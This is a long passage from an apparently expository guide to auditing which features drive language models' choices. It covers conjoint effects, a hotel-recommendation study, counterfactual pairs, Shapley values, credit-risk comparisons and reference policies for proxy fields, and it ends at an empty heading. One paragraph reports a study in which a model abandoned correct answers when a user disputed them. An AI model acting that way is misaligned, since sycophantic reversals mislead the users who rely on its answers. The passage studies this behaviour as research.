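Log-odds mean little to most people who commission these tests, who would rather know how often a feature changes the outcome. Hainmueller, Yamamoto and Hopkins, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), introduced a measure for survey experiments that answers this directly. The *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, is the average change in the probability that the model chooses an option when one feature moves from one level to another and the rest vary at random. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), it is

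$$\text{AMCE}_j(\ell, \ell_0) = E\left[\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right]$$

where $j$ is the feature, $\ell$ is its new level, $\ell_0$ is the level it is compared with, and $A_{-j}$ stands for all the option's other features. $\bar{Y}$ is the probability of choosing an option with those features, averaged over the options it competes against. The $E$ means an average over the mix of other features in the test.

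When the tester has assigned the features independently and at random, they can estimate an AMCE by subtraction. If a model chooses 38% of the hotels with a high rating and 6% of those with a low one, the AMCE of the rating is 32 percentage points. This method does not fit a logistic curve, so the estimate does not depend on whether such a curve suits the data.

All AMCEs have the same unit, but they still depend on how random the model's choices are and on the mix of cases. The drug example shows both effects. The table gives the average change in the probability that the model chooses drug A when A's safety rises from B's level to one level above. In one test the drugs always have equal efficacy, and in the other their efficacy always differs by two levels, with A better half the time.

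| Weights (safety, efficacy) | Equal efficacy | Efficacy differs by two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 15 points | 13 points |
| 1.2, 0.8 | 27 points | 17 points |
| 2.4, 1.6 | 42 points | 15 points |

The relative priorities are the same in every row. Noisier choices usually shrink the effect, as they do throughout the middle column. But in the last column, the most consistent model has a smaller effect than the model above it. When efficacy differs by two levels, it almost completely determines that model's choice, so a one-step difference in safety rarely changes it. A tester who compares the AMCEs of two models should therefore give both the same cases and compare the ratios between features as well as the sizes of the AMCEs.

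An *importance share* turns AMCEs into percentages. The tester divides each feature's range, which is the gap between the AMCEs of its most and least favourable levels, by the sum of the ranges for all features. Ranges of 30, 15 and 5 points give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Testing a narrower spread of prices lowers price's share and raises all the others. Sampling error gives irrelevant features a small positive share, because a range can never be negative.

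### Checking the fitted weights

Some models choose mostly by the order of the options. Kireyev showed every pair in both orders and found that five of the 28 models picked the option listed first 88% to 100% of the time. He excluded these models from his preference estimates. A regression would still have produced coefficients for them, so a tester should check how often a model picks the first-listed option before interpreting its weights.

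The main test of the weights is whether they predict decisions that were not used to fit them. Freedman and Toni fitted their regressions on 400 problems per theme and tested them on 100 others. Across the three main themes, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' answers, compared with about 50% for guessing. A rule that gives every attribute the same weight and picks the option with the higher total predicted 69.2%, and a rule that picks the option that is better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. The regressions' 11-point advantage over equal weights is evidence that the models put more weight on some attributes than others.

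The models' inconsistency limits any such score. When Freedman and Toni compared a model's twelve answers to the same test problem, pairs of answers matched 73.3% of the time. If a model picks its more common option with probability $q$, two answers match with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 0.733 when $q$ is 0.84. So a predictor that gives one answer per problem could be right at most about 84% of the time, and less if the model answers some problems more consistently than others. The regressions came close to that limit.

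Quite different weights can predict choices equally well, so good predictions do not prove that each weight is right, and it helps to refit the data with fewer assumptions. Freedman and Toni's regression assumes that a two-level advantage counts exactly twice as much as a one-level advantage. When they estimated separate weights for one and two levels, the score was still 80.4%, and the main driver stayed the same in about 96% of cases. A more flexible fit, based on the results for each exact combination of differences, scored 80.6% and gave the same main driver in about 93% of cases.

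The weight of one feature may also depend on the value of another, which is called an *interaction*. A tester can look for one by adding a term for a combination of features, such as a high rating with many reviews. Whether an interaction appears can depend on the unit. Suppose that having many reviews always multiplies a hotel's odds of selection by 1.7. A poorly rated hotel might go from 6% to 10%, and a highly rated one from 38% to 51%. In percentage points, the increase is about three times as large for the highly rated hotel, but in log-odds the two increases are equal, so there is no interaction.

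Interactions can also give a feature an AMCE of zero even when it influences choices. If a swimming pool raised a hotel's chances by 10 points for families and lowered them by 10 points for an equal number of business travellers, its AMCE would be zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) makes this point and proposes a test of whether a feature matters in any way. The tester redraws the feature's values at random many times, then uses a machine-learning method that can detect interactions to check whether the real values are more strongly related to the choices than the redrawn ones.

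Margins of error have to allow for related decisions, as in the hiring tests. A model that recommends one of five hotels necessarily rejects the other four. Kireyev showed each of his 450 pairs of hotels several times. To estimate the uncertainty, he drew 450 pairs at random with replacement, kept all the decisions about each pair together, refitted the regression, and repeated this 500 times. The spread of the 500 estimates shows how much the weights depend on which hotels were in the test.

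Before claiming that a feature has no effect, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The tester first decides, before seeing the data, the smallest effect that would matter, say 1.5 points. The tester then runs two tests, one to rule out an effect of +1.5 points or more and one to rule out an effect of −1.5 or less. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. Suppose the estimated effect of postcode is 0.5 points. If the interval runs from −3 to 4, the effect is not statistically significant, but it could still be large enough to matter. An interval from −0.4 to 1.4 would show that the effect is negligible.

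### An audit of hotel recommendations

Baig and colleagues applied most of these methods in their hotel study, a preprint from June 2026. Baig and Ali are affiliated with Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also provided the computing resources. The researchers fixed the design and analysis plan before collecting the main data. Eight of the twelve models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were already old when the preprint appeared. The other four were Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The results are therefore a weak guide to newer systems from Google or OpenAI.

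Each model made 3,024 choices in the main test. Every prompt described a traveller, listed five invented hotels, and asked for one recommendation with a one- or two-sentence reason. The traveller was on a business trip, in a family watching its budget, or in a couple who cared about sustainability. All the hotels had four stars and were near the city centre, and their other features varied independently. The table averages the effects over the twelve models.

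| Feature | Change | Effect on recommendation (points) | Importance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 3.9 to 4.7 | +31.6 | 35.7% |
| Price per night | $129 to $249 | −30.0 | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | Absent to present | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 45 to 2,100 | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| List position | First to fifth | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Ownership | Independent to chain | −1.8 | 2.0% |
| Latest review | 11 months to 3 days old | +1.6 | 1.7% |
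| Management replies to reviews | Absent to present | +0.1 | 0.1% |

These are large effects for a choice among five hotels, where the average hotel has a 20% chance of being recommended. Each rating appeared equally often, so the figures imply that the models recommended about 6% of the hotels rated 3.9 and 38% of those rated 4.7.

For price, the same calculation gives about 37% at $129, 16% at $189 and 7% at $249. A hotel loses 21 percentage points with the first $60 increase and 9 with the next. Much of this apparent drop in the models' price sensitivity comes from measuring in percentage points, since a hotel at 16% cannot lose another 21. In log-odds, the two falls are closer, at about 1.15 and 0.90.

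The flattening matters when the effects are converted into money. Baig and colleagues divided the other effects by the average effect of a dollar, which was 0.25 points (30.0/120). Being listed first was worth 2.9 points more than the average of the other positions, or $11.70 a night. The same calculation would give about $8 using only the first $60 of the price range and about $20 using only the second $60.

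The average position effect of 2.9 points describes hardly any of the models. Position had almost no effect in most of them, but in Gemini 2.0 Flash the first-listed hotel had an advantage of about 26 points. If all twelve models count equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for 2.2 of the 2.9 points, and the average for the other eleven is about 0.8. The effect of eco-certification also varied widely, from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. The narrow 95% confidence interval for the average eco-certification effect, 11.0 to 12.2 points, describes these twelve models and would be a poor prediction for a thirteenth.

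Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give eco-certification more weight than people do. Part of this effect comes from the prompts, because one of the three traveller profiles was a couple who said that sustainability mattered. Certification was worth $65 a night with the couple in the prompt, but still $39 with the business traveller and $37 with the family. The comparison with people is also indirect, because it relies on published studies with other designs and measures, and no human travellers chose between the same hotels.

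An equivalence test supports the finding that management replies made no meaningful difference on average. The effect was 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 0.73, well inside the limit of 1.5 points that the researchers had set in advance. The effect was also close to zero for each of the three travellers, so the average isn't the result of large opposite effects cancelling out. However, the test only compared descriptions that included the line "Management responds to guest reviews" with descriptions that omitted it. A line saying that management ignores its guests might have made a difference.

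The rating had a larger effect when a hotel had more reviews. Baig and colleagues think this is because the models treat the number of reviews as a sign of how credible the rating is. That may be true, but they tested the interaction in percentage points, where a pattern like this can appear even if the models just add up the two features. The same test in log-odds would be more informative.

Most of the robustness checks went well. The effects varied little over nine wordings of the prompt, with standard deviations of at most 1.5 points, and presenting the hotels as web search results changed no effect by more than 1.3 points. However, the researchers had chosen 40 hotel names to be neutral, and a joint test showed that the names affected the recommendations. The effect of each name was small, and random assignment kept the names from distorting the other estimates.

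The drug example shows why Baig and colleagues go too far when they call AMCEs "scale-free" and compare models on that basis. They do report that the rating effect was 1.07 times the price effect at a temperature of 0.7 and 1.06 times at zero. But in the repeat test, eight of the eleven models already gave the same answer every time at 0.7, so lowering the temperature could hardly have changed their choices.

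Finally, the researchers compared the reasons the models gave with the measured effects. For each model, they used a keyword list to count how often its reasons mentioned each feature, then ranked the features separately by these counts and by importance share. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.59 and 0.85 across models, with a median of about 0.69. The reasons therefore reflected the broad order of importance, but with only eight features, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

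The mismatches involved specific features. The models rarely mentioned the number of reviews, although it had an importance share of 9.4%. One model mentioned the hotel's brand or ownership in 55% of its reasons, but that feature's average share was only 2.0%. No model mentioned list position in more than 0.7% of its reasons. That fits most of the models, since position hardly affected their choices. But with Gemini 2.0 Flash, being listed first raised a hotel's chances by about 26 points.

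## Measuring reliance by changing one feature at a time

A regression estimates a feature's influence by comparing many cases. A tester can also take one case, change one feature and ask the model again. The two versions are a *counterfactual pair*. If a loan model always approves an applicant with an affluent postcode and always refuses the same applicant with a poor postcode, the postcode determines that decision, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the form of a regression equation.

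Most models' answers vary, so the tester compares probabilities. In case $i$, the effect of moving a feature from level $a$ to level $b$ is

$$\delta_i = p_i(b) - p_i(a)$$

where $p_i(a)$ and $p_i(b)$ are the probabilities of approval at each level, with everything else in the case unchanged. The mean effect is the average of $\delta_i$ over all the cases. If the tester builds the cases by drawing every feature independently, and the model judges one case at a time, this average is the AMCE. The tester can also start from real applications, in which case the average describes the mix of applicants the bank receives.

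A pair only shows how the model responds to a change in the text. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that medical tests that swap a patient's race or sex measure the response to a description, and can't show what would have happened to a patient who really belonged to another group.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Sometimes the tester only wants to know whether a decision changes, in whichever direction. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, define two measures for this purpose, which they used to check the reasons that models give. The *necessity* of a feature is how often changing it changes the decision. Its *sufficiency* is how often the decision stays the same when the tester keeps that feature and removes the others. Averaged over $n$ cases, they are

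$$N_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\left[M(x_i^{-f}) \neq y_i\right] \qquad S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\left[M(x_i^{+f}) = y_i\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the model's original decision, $M$ is its decision on the altered case, $x_i^{-f}$ is the case with only feature $f$ changed, and $x_i^{+f}$ is the case with only $f$ kept. Pawar and colleagues estimated each probability from three answers.

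The two measures can disagree completely. The table shows what two simple rules decide about an applicant with a high income and large savings.

| Rule for approval | Lower the income | Lower both | Keep only the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income or savings | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Income and savings | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the "or" rule, income has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 for this applicant. Under the "and" rule, the figures are reversed. The two measures also disagree in real models, though less sharply. Pawar and colleagues had models recommend financial advisers to clients. Each model cited three client features, and the rankings of those features by necessity and by sufficiency had average correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35.

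A test of sufficiency also needs a comparison with a blank application. If a model approves applications with all the facts removed, every feature will appear sufficient for approval.

### Effects that cancel and facts that overlap

Opposite effects can cancel out when averaged. If an affluent postcode raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points for salaried applicants and lowers it by 20 for an equal number of self-employed ones, the mean effect is zero. Analysing the two groups separately would reveal this, but the tester would have to think of comparing them.

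Opposite effects can cancel in an average, so *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) also counts changed decisions in individual cases. But a count doesn't show the direction of the changes. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how eleven models respond when a user disputes their answer. They found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers. A single rate of changed answers combines both kinds of change, so a tester should also report the signed average.

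Single changes can also miss reliance. Under the "income or savings" rule, changing either feature alone doesn't affect the decision for an applicant who has both, although the model relies on nothing else. The decision is *overdetermined*, meaning that more than one fact is enough to produce it. The mean effect then depends heavily on who is in the test. If half the applicants at each income level have savings, raising income from low to high increases approvals from 50% to 100%, but if 90% have savings, the same change adds only 10 percentage points. Testers can detect overdetermination by changing features together, starting with those that a lender might accept as substitutes. Testing every pair soon requires many tests, since twelve features make 66 pairs.

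The same problem arises when a prompt states one fact twice, such as when an applicant's income appears on the form and again in a covering letter. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each part of a prompt by the information it adds to the rest, and they show that exact duplicates both score zero. They consider this an advantage, because repetition shouldn't make a statement look more important. But a tester who concluded from the two zeros that the model doesn't rely on income could be wrong. To measure reliance on a fact, the tester has to change every mention of it, which also avoids sending the model a file that contradicts itself.

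### The unchanged prompt as a baseline

Suppose a model approves a certain applicant half the time. If the tester sends the same prompt three times, then sends it another three times, the two approval rates will differ by 31 points on average in absolute terms. For $m$ answers in each set, the average gap is

$$\binom{2m}{m}\Big/4^m$$

which is 0.31 for three answers, 0.18 for ten and 0.10 for thirty. A tester who averages absolute differences over many cases could therefore report large effects for a feature that the model ignores. Signed differences don't have this problem, because chance raises them as often as it lowers them.

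To correct absolute differences for chance variation, researchers can ask the unchanged prompt again, the same number of times, and subtract the absolute difference between its two sets of answers. The result averages zero for a feature with no effect, but it can be much smaller than a real effect. If a change raises the probability of approval from 50% to 70%, three answers to each version differ by 34 points on average. Two sets of three answers to the unchanged prompt differ by 31 points on average, so the subtraction leaves 3 points, although the true effect is 20.

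Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the exact relation for the *flip rate*, which is how often one answer to the original differs from one answer to the changed version. For a yes-or-no decision it is

$$d = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + \delta^2$$

where $f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$ is how often two answers to the original prompt differ, $f_1$ is the same for the changed prompt, and $\delta$ is the effect. With approval rates of 50% and 70%, $f_0$ is 0.50, $f_1$ is 0.42 and $\delta^2$ is 0.04, so the flip rate is 0.46 + 0.04, or 0.50. This is exactly how often the original prompt disagrees with itself, and a tester who repeated only the original would see no sign of a 20-point effect. Repeating both versions gives a baseline of 0.46, and the square root of the excess recovers the 20 points. Squares also can't cancel. If postcode adds 20 points for half the applicants and subtracts 20 for the rest, the average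 of $\delta^2$ is still 0.04 while the mean effect is zero, and the combination shows that there are opposing effects. The excess is hard to measure when effects are small, however, because a 10-point effect adds only 1 point to the flip rate.

The noise can be considerable. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical decision system ten times on each of sixteen invented patients without changing anything, and 8.7% of pairs of answers disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for deciding whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Averages can hide this instability. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when a language model judged the same set of answers twice, the total score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the outcomes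 for individual prompts changed.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but may not remove it. At zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines gave the same answer every time a prompt was repeated, but a model hosted by a provider still gave different answers. Perfect agreement across repeats can also be misleading, because some services store a reply and send it again when they receive the same prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists this caching as a threat to repeat tests.

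One answer to each version is enough to find the direction of an effect if there are many cases. In Gao and colleagues' hiring data, among the pairs where GPT-3.5 Turbo answered differently for the two names, 953 favoured the White name and 443 favoured the other name. If noise alone had caused these differences, the pairs would have split about evenly. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, compares the actual split with an even one.

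### Deleting, masking and replacing

The measured effect also depends on what the tester puts in place of the original fact.

| Change to "Income: £60,000" | What the change tests | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line | The decision without the fact | The application may look incomplete |
| Write "Income: unknown" | The decision without the fact, in the same layout | The model may treat a missing income as a bad sign |
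| Write "Income: £20,000" | The effect of a large change | The value may clash with the rest of the file |
| Write "Income: £58,000" | The effect of a small change | Decisions change only near a threshold |

A bank that wants to know whether it can stop collecting a fact should delete that fact from the prompt, while one that wants to know whether richer applicants do better should change the income. Either way, it should alter the whole field at once. *TabSHAP* (2026), which measures how much each field matters to models that classify rows of a table, removes "Age: 50" as a unit because deleting fragments can corrupt the prompt.

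Pawar and colleagues compared several of these changes on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case, they changed the client feature that the model had named as most important to its choice of adviser. Replacing the feature's value with the most different one available changed the recommendation in 61.5% of trials, while replacing it with "[UNKNOWN]" did so in 53.1%. On another set of clients, the most different value changed 57.3% of recommendations and a similar value changed 41.2%.

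Their other task, rating the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5, gave a more puzzling result. Replacing the passage that a model had named as most important with a different kind of risk changed the score in 70.6% of trials. Merely rewording that passage changed the score in 31.1%, and rewording the passages the models ranked second and third had almost the same effect. Either noise or a general sensitivity to wording would produce such an even pattern. The study doesn't report how often the score changed when the prompt stayed the same, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

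### Recognising a cue and being moved by it

A model may fail to respond to a feature because it misread it, or because it read it correctly but gave it no weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) describes an experiment that separates these explanations. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree, and tested 13 models. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which location the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

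The table gives effects in percentage points for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. "Event time" is how much more often a model chose a report when the report described noon instead of 8 a.m. A negative figure for text order means that the model favoured the report it read last.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
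|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models could almost always identify the better source, but swapping the records changed none of Qwen3.8-27B's choices and reversed all of GPT-6 Sol's. Misreading can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both before and after the swap, the effect was still 0.7 points.

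Cancellation can't explain the zero for Qwen3.8-27B either. Its 95% interval, found by resampling the scenarios, runs from 0.0 to 0.0. If the swap had moved some choices one way and some the other, the resampled averages would have varied, so the model must have made the same choice before and after the swap in every scenario. Some other part of the prompt may have determined those choices, and a better record might still change the model's choice in scenarios where the other evidence is more evenly matched.

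The influence of another cue, whether two reports came from independent evidence, did depend on the setting. Its effect on GPT-6 Sol was 0.7 points in one test and 42.3 points in another, probably because the first test also varied the sources' records, which determined almost every choice. Averaging over conditions hides similar differences. The effect of text order in GPT-5.4 averaged −13.8 points, but it was −1.7 when the reported event was early and −26.0 when it was late.

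Zhang and colleagues also tried to change what the models relied on. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points over all 500 scenarios. Presenting the same facts as a structured record and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points. The rule told the model to consider how reliable each source had been, so much of that last increase may come from the model following the instruction. Neither change appreciably affected how much Qwen3.5-9B relied on the records.

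As a control, the experiment added irrelevant text of about the same length. This left the effect of the records in Qwen3.5-27B near zero but cut the effect of text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points. A tester who adds or deletes a sentence should therefore compare the result with the effect of adding or deleting an irrelevant one. Ordinary noise was small, as repeating the original requests in three Qwen models changed between 0.4% and 1.4% of the answers. The scenarios are artificial, however, and don't establish which report is true, so a large response to a source's record isn't necessarily correct.

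### Permutation importance and Shapley values

Analysts of machine-learning models often want a single figure for how much a model relies on each feature, and *permutation importance* provides one by shuffling that feature's values. To measure reliance on income in the loan example, the tester gives each applicant the income of another applicant chosen at random and counts how many decisions change. Half the applicants have high incomes, so shuffling changes the income level of about half of them. About half the decisions therefore change if the model decides by income alone, and none change if it decides by postcode alone.

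The usual version measures the loss of accuracy instead. If a model approved every applicant with an even reference number, shuffling the numbers would change half its decisions but not its accuracy. Both versions share a drawback with independent randomisation. When features are correlated, many of the shuffled applications combine values that the bank rarely sees together.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The tester starts with all of an applicant's features hidden, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the probability of approval. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

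$$\phi_f = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\left[v(S \cup \{f\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over every set of features that excludes $f$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The value $v(S)$ is the average probability of approval when the features in $S$ have the applicant's own values and the tester fills in the rest from other applicants.

If half of all applicants have a high income and half, independently, have savings, the "income or savings" rule approves 75% of them. This is the probability of approval before any features are revealed. For the applicant with both features, revealing income first raises the probability to 100%, and revealing savings afterwards adds nothing. In the other order, savings add the 25 points and income adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 12.5 points, whereas changing one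 feature at a time gave zero for both. These values depend on the comparison group. If the tester fills in the hidden features from applicants who have neither, the starting probability is 0% and each feature gets 50 points.

When features are correlated, the tester has to choose how to fill in the hidden values. Suppose the model decides by postcode alone, and the applicant has a high income and an affluent postcode. The tester can draw the hidden value from all applicants, or only from those who match this applicant on the feature already revealed.

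| | Drawn from all applicants | Drawn from similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with nothing revealed | 50% | 50% |
| Approval with income revealed | 50% | 90% |
| Approval with postcode revealed | 100% | 100% |
| Approval with both revealed | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value of income | 0 points | 20 points |
| Shapley value of postcode | 50 points | 30 points |

Because a high income predicts an affluent postcode, drawing from similar applicants gives income 20 points even though the model doesn't use it. Drawing from all applicants measures reliance correctly, but it creates the same unlikely combinations as shuffling.

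To summarise a dataset, analysts usually average the absolute Shapley values so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. Noise inflates absolute values here too. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that random variation in a language model's answers undermines the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive, such as the guarantee that a feature with no influence gets a value of zero.

### Credit risk in language models and LightGBM

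AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, computed Shapley values for three small open language models that estimated whether borrowers would repay loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. Each loan had 21 features. For comparison, the researchers trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, on about 317,000 past loans. The language models had no such training. LightGBM scored a repaid loan higher than a defaulted one 73% of the time, compared with 61% to 67% for the language models.

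The table shows the average absolute contribution of some features to the predicted probability of repayment, in percentage points, over a sample of 250 loans.

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Sub-grade | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
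| Share of credit limit in use | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Length of loan | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The most striking difference, that LightGBM relied mainly on the sub-grade and the language models on the grade, is probably the least meaningful, because a sub-grade such as B3 already contains the grade B. The models may have used much the same information from different fields. Filling in hidden features from other loans can also produce a file with grade E and sub-grade A1, so part of the value for grade reflects how a model handles a contradiction. It is harder to explain by the overlap between grade and sub-grade why all three language models made little or no use of the length of the loan.

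AlMarri and colleagues also asked the models whether particular features help or hurt the chance of repayment. All three answered that a high ratio of debt to income hurts it, but Gemma's Shapley values had the opposite direction at high ratios. A follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), made this comparison for four small models on three financial datasets. The stated direction agreed with the Shapley values for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and prompt. Guessing among "positive", "negative" and "neutral" would give 33%. But the prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", which a model could take as a question about borrowers in general. The low agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can describe their own decisions.

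Shapley values also take many requests to compute. The researchers estimated about 440 requests per loan, or 110,000 per model. Baig and colleagues measured the effects of eight hotel features with 3,024 choices per model.

### Choosing between pairs and regression

Pairs work better when the question concerns one feature, such as a name that signals race. They also suit long prose files, because the tester can change one fact without coding the rest as features. Regression is more efficient when there are many features to weigh.

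In the hiring example, detecting a 2-point effect took about 1,130 pairs, or 2,260 decisions, against 19,600 decisions on unrelated candidates. But each further feature needs another 1,130 altered cases, while the same 19,600 randomised cases can be used to measure every two-level feature at once. The two methods need the same number of decisions at about 16 features. They would be equal at fewer features for a model whose answers change more often between the two versions of a case, because each feature would need more pairs.

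Using both methods is worthwhile for a decision that matters. A regression fitted to randomised cases gives the weights and predicts the effect of changing one feature, and pairs built from real cases test those predictions. In the earlier drug example, the model chose drug A 40% of the time when A was one level safer and B was two levels more effective. The regression predicts that making the drugs equally effective would raise A's share to 77%. The tester can make that change and ask the model again. If A's share barely moves, the regression has missed something about that case, such as an interaction or a feature that isn't on the list.

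## Judging whether the reliance is warranted

Suppose a bank finds that changing an applicant's postcode from poor to affluent raises its loan model's approval rate by 20 percentage points. To judge whether that is a problem, the bank needs to know how much postcode helps predict repayment beyond what income and employment already predict. The model should ignore postcode if it adds nothing, but if it adds a lot, 20 points may be too small an effect.

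To decide whether the reliance is warranted, the bank needs a *reference policy*, an explicit set of weights to judge the model's by. It should make the same changes to the same applications for both the reference policy and the model, and count how often each one's decision changes. The drug example showed that a weight's effect depends on the cases, so a figure from other applications would not be comparable.

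### Where a reference policy comes from

| Reference policy | Weights it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that generated the outcomes | Those a fully informed decision-maker would use | Known only for invented cases |
| A statistical learner given the same examples as the model | Those the available evidence supports | Depends on the learner's assumptions |
| The organisation's past decisions | Those its staff applied | The staff may have been wrong or unfair |

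The true rule and the learner can disagree because the learner is fitted to a finite number of examples. In a sample of 80 borrowers, a feature unrelated to repayment will typically correlate with it by chance at around 0.11 (1/√80), positive or negative. A learner fitted to those borrowers may give the feature some weight, and it would be harsh to fault a language model for doing the same.

The learner also needs to get the same examples as the model. In the credit study, only LightGBM had past loans to learn from. In their follow-up, AlMarri and colleagues found that the language models agreed with LightGBM on the direction of a feature's effect only 50% to 60% of the time. The weights the language models give to features therefore differ from those that a large record of loans supports, but the models can't have misread that record, because they were never given it.

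### Ranking patients whose true risk is known

*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compared four language models with the true rule and with a learner. Each prompt described two patients by 6, 12 or 18 numerical fields, and the model had to choose which one to treat first. Wu and Xiao simulated the patients, so they knew exactly what every field predicted. Two-thirds of the fields, with names such as "creatinine marker", always contributed to a patient's risk.

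The other third were *proxies*, features correlated with a protected attribute (such as race) that the prompt doesn't show. A hidden label put each patient in one of two groups, and patients in one group tended to have higher proxy values. Wu and Xiao could set the proxies' contribution to risk to zero or raise it in steps.

To measure reliance, they changed only the proxies of one patient in each of 99 pairs, from the values that patient would have had in one group to those in the other. Reliance is the resulting change in the probability that the model picks this patient, averaged over the pairs and both orders of presentation.

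The prompts in the main test included 80 other patients with their risk scores. The learner, a Bayesian linear regression, estimated its weights from the same 80 patients as

$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X + 0.25\,I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where each row of $X$ holds a constant and one patient's fields, and $y$ holds the risk scores. The term $0.25\,I$ pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The learner starts with the knowledge that risk is a weighted sum and how noisy the scores are, but doesn't know which fields are worthless. This is a considerable advantage. With twelve fields and worthless proxies, the learner ranked 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 70% for the language models.

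The table gives reliance in percentage points for twelve fields, with proxies named after biomarkers.

| | Worthless proxies | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.0 | 6.1 | 17.2 | 27.3 |
| Learner | 0.0 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.2 | 22.2 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25.3 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
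| GPT-5.6 Terra, average of two later runs | 21.2 | 26.3 | 31.3 | 28.0 |

When the proxies were worthless, the learner's reliance was zero and the models' was 21 to 29 points. Their reliance was about as high without examples, but that prompt, unlike the ones with examples, included a statement that higher values meant greater severity, so the models may just have been following it.

As the proxies became more predictive, the models barely adjusted. Wu and Xiao fitted a line to each model's results:

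$$\text{model's reliance} = \alpha + \gamma \times \text{learner's reliance}$$

A slope $\gamma$ of 1 means the model adjusts as much as the learner, and 0 means it doesn't adjust at all. Averaged over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, the slope was 0.05, with one-sided 95% bounds of −0.04 and 0.13. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Terra is less certain. It was 0.08 in the main test but 0.28 in the later runs, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

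DeepSeek's results show why a tester needs the reference. Its reliance was 24 points when the learner's was zero, and 21 points when the learner's was 23. A test that reported only whether the proxies changed the decision would give the same result in both cases. Yet almost all of the 24 points is excess, while the 21 points is close to what the evidence supports. DeepSeek's reliance hardly changed as the correct amount rose, so it didn't reach the right level by learning from the examples.

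### What the flat slope could mean

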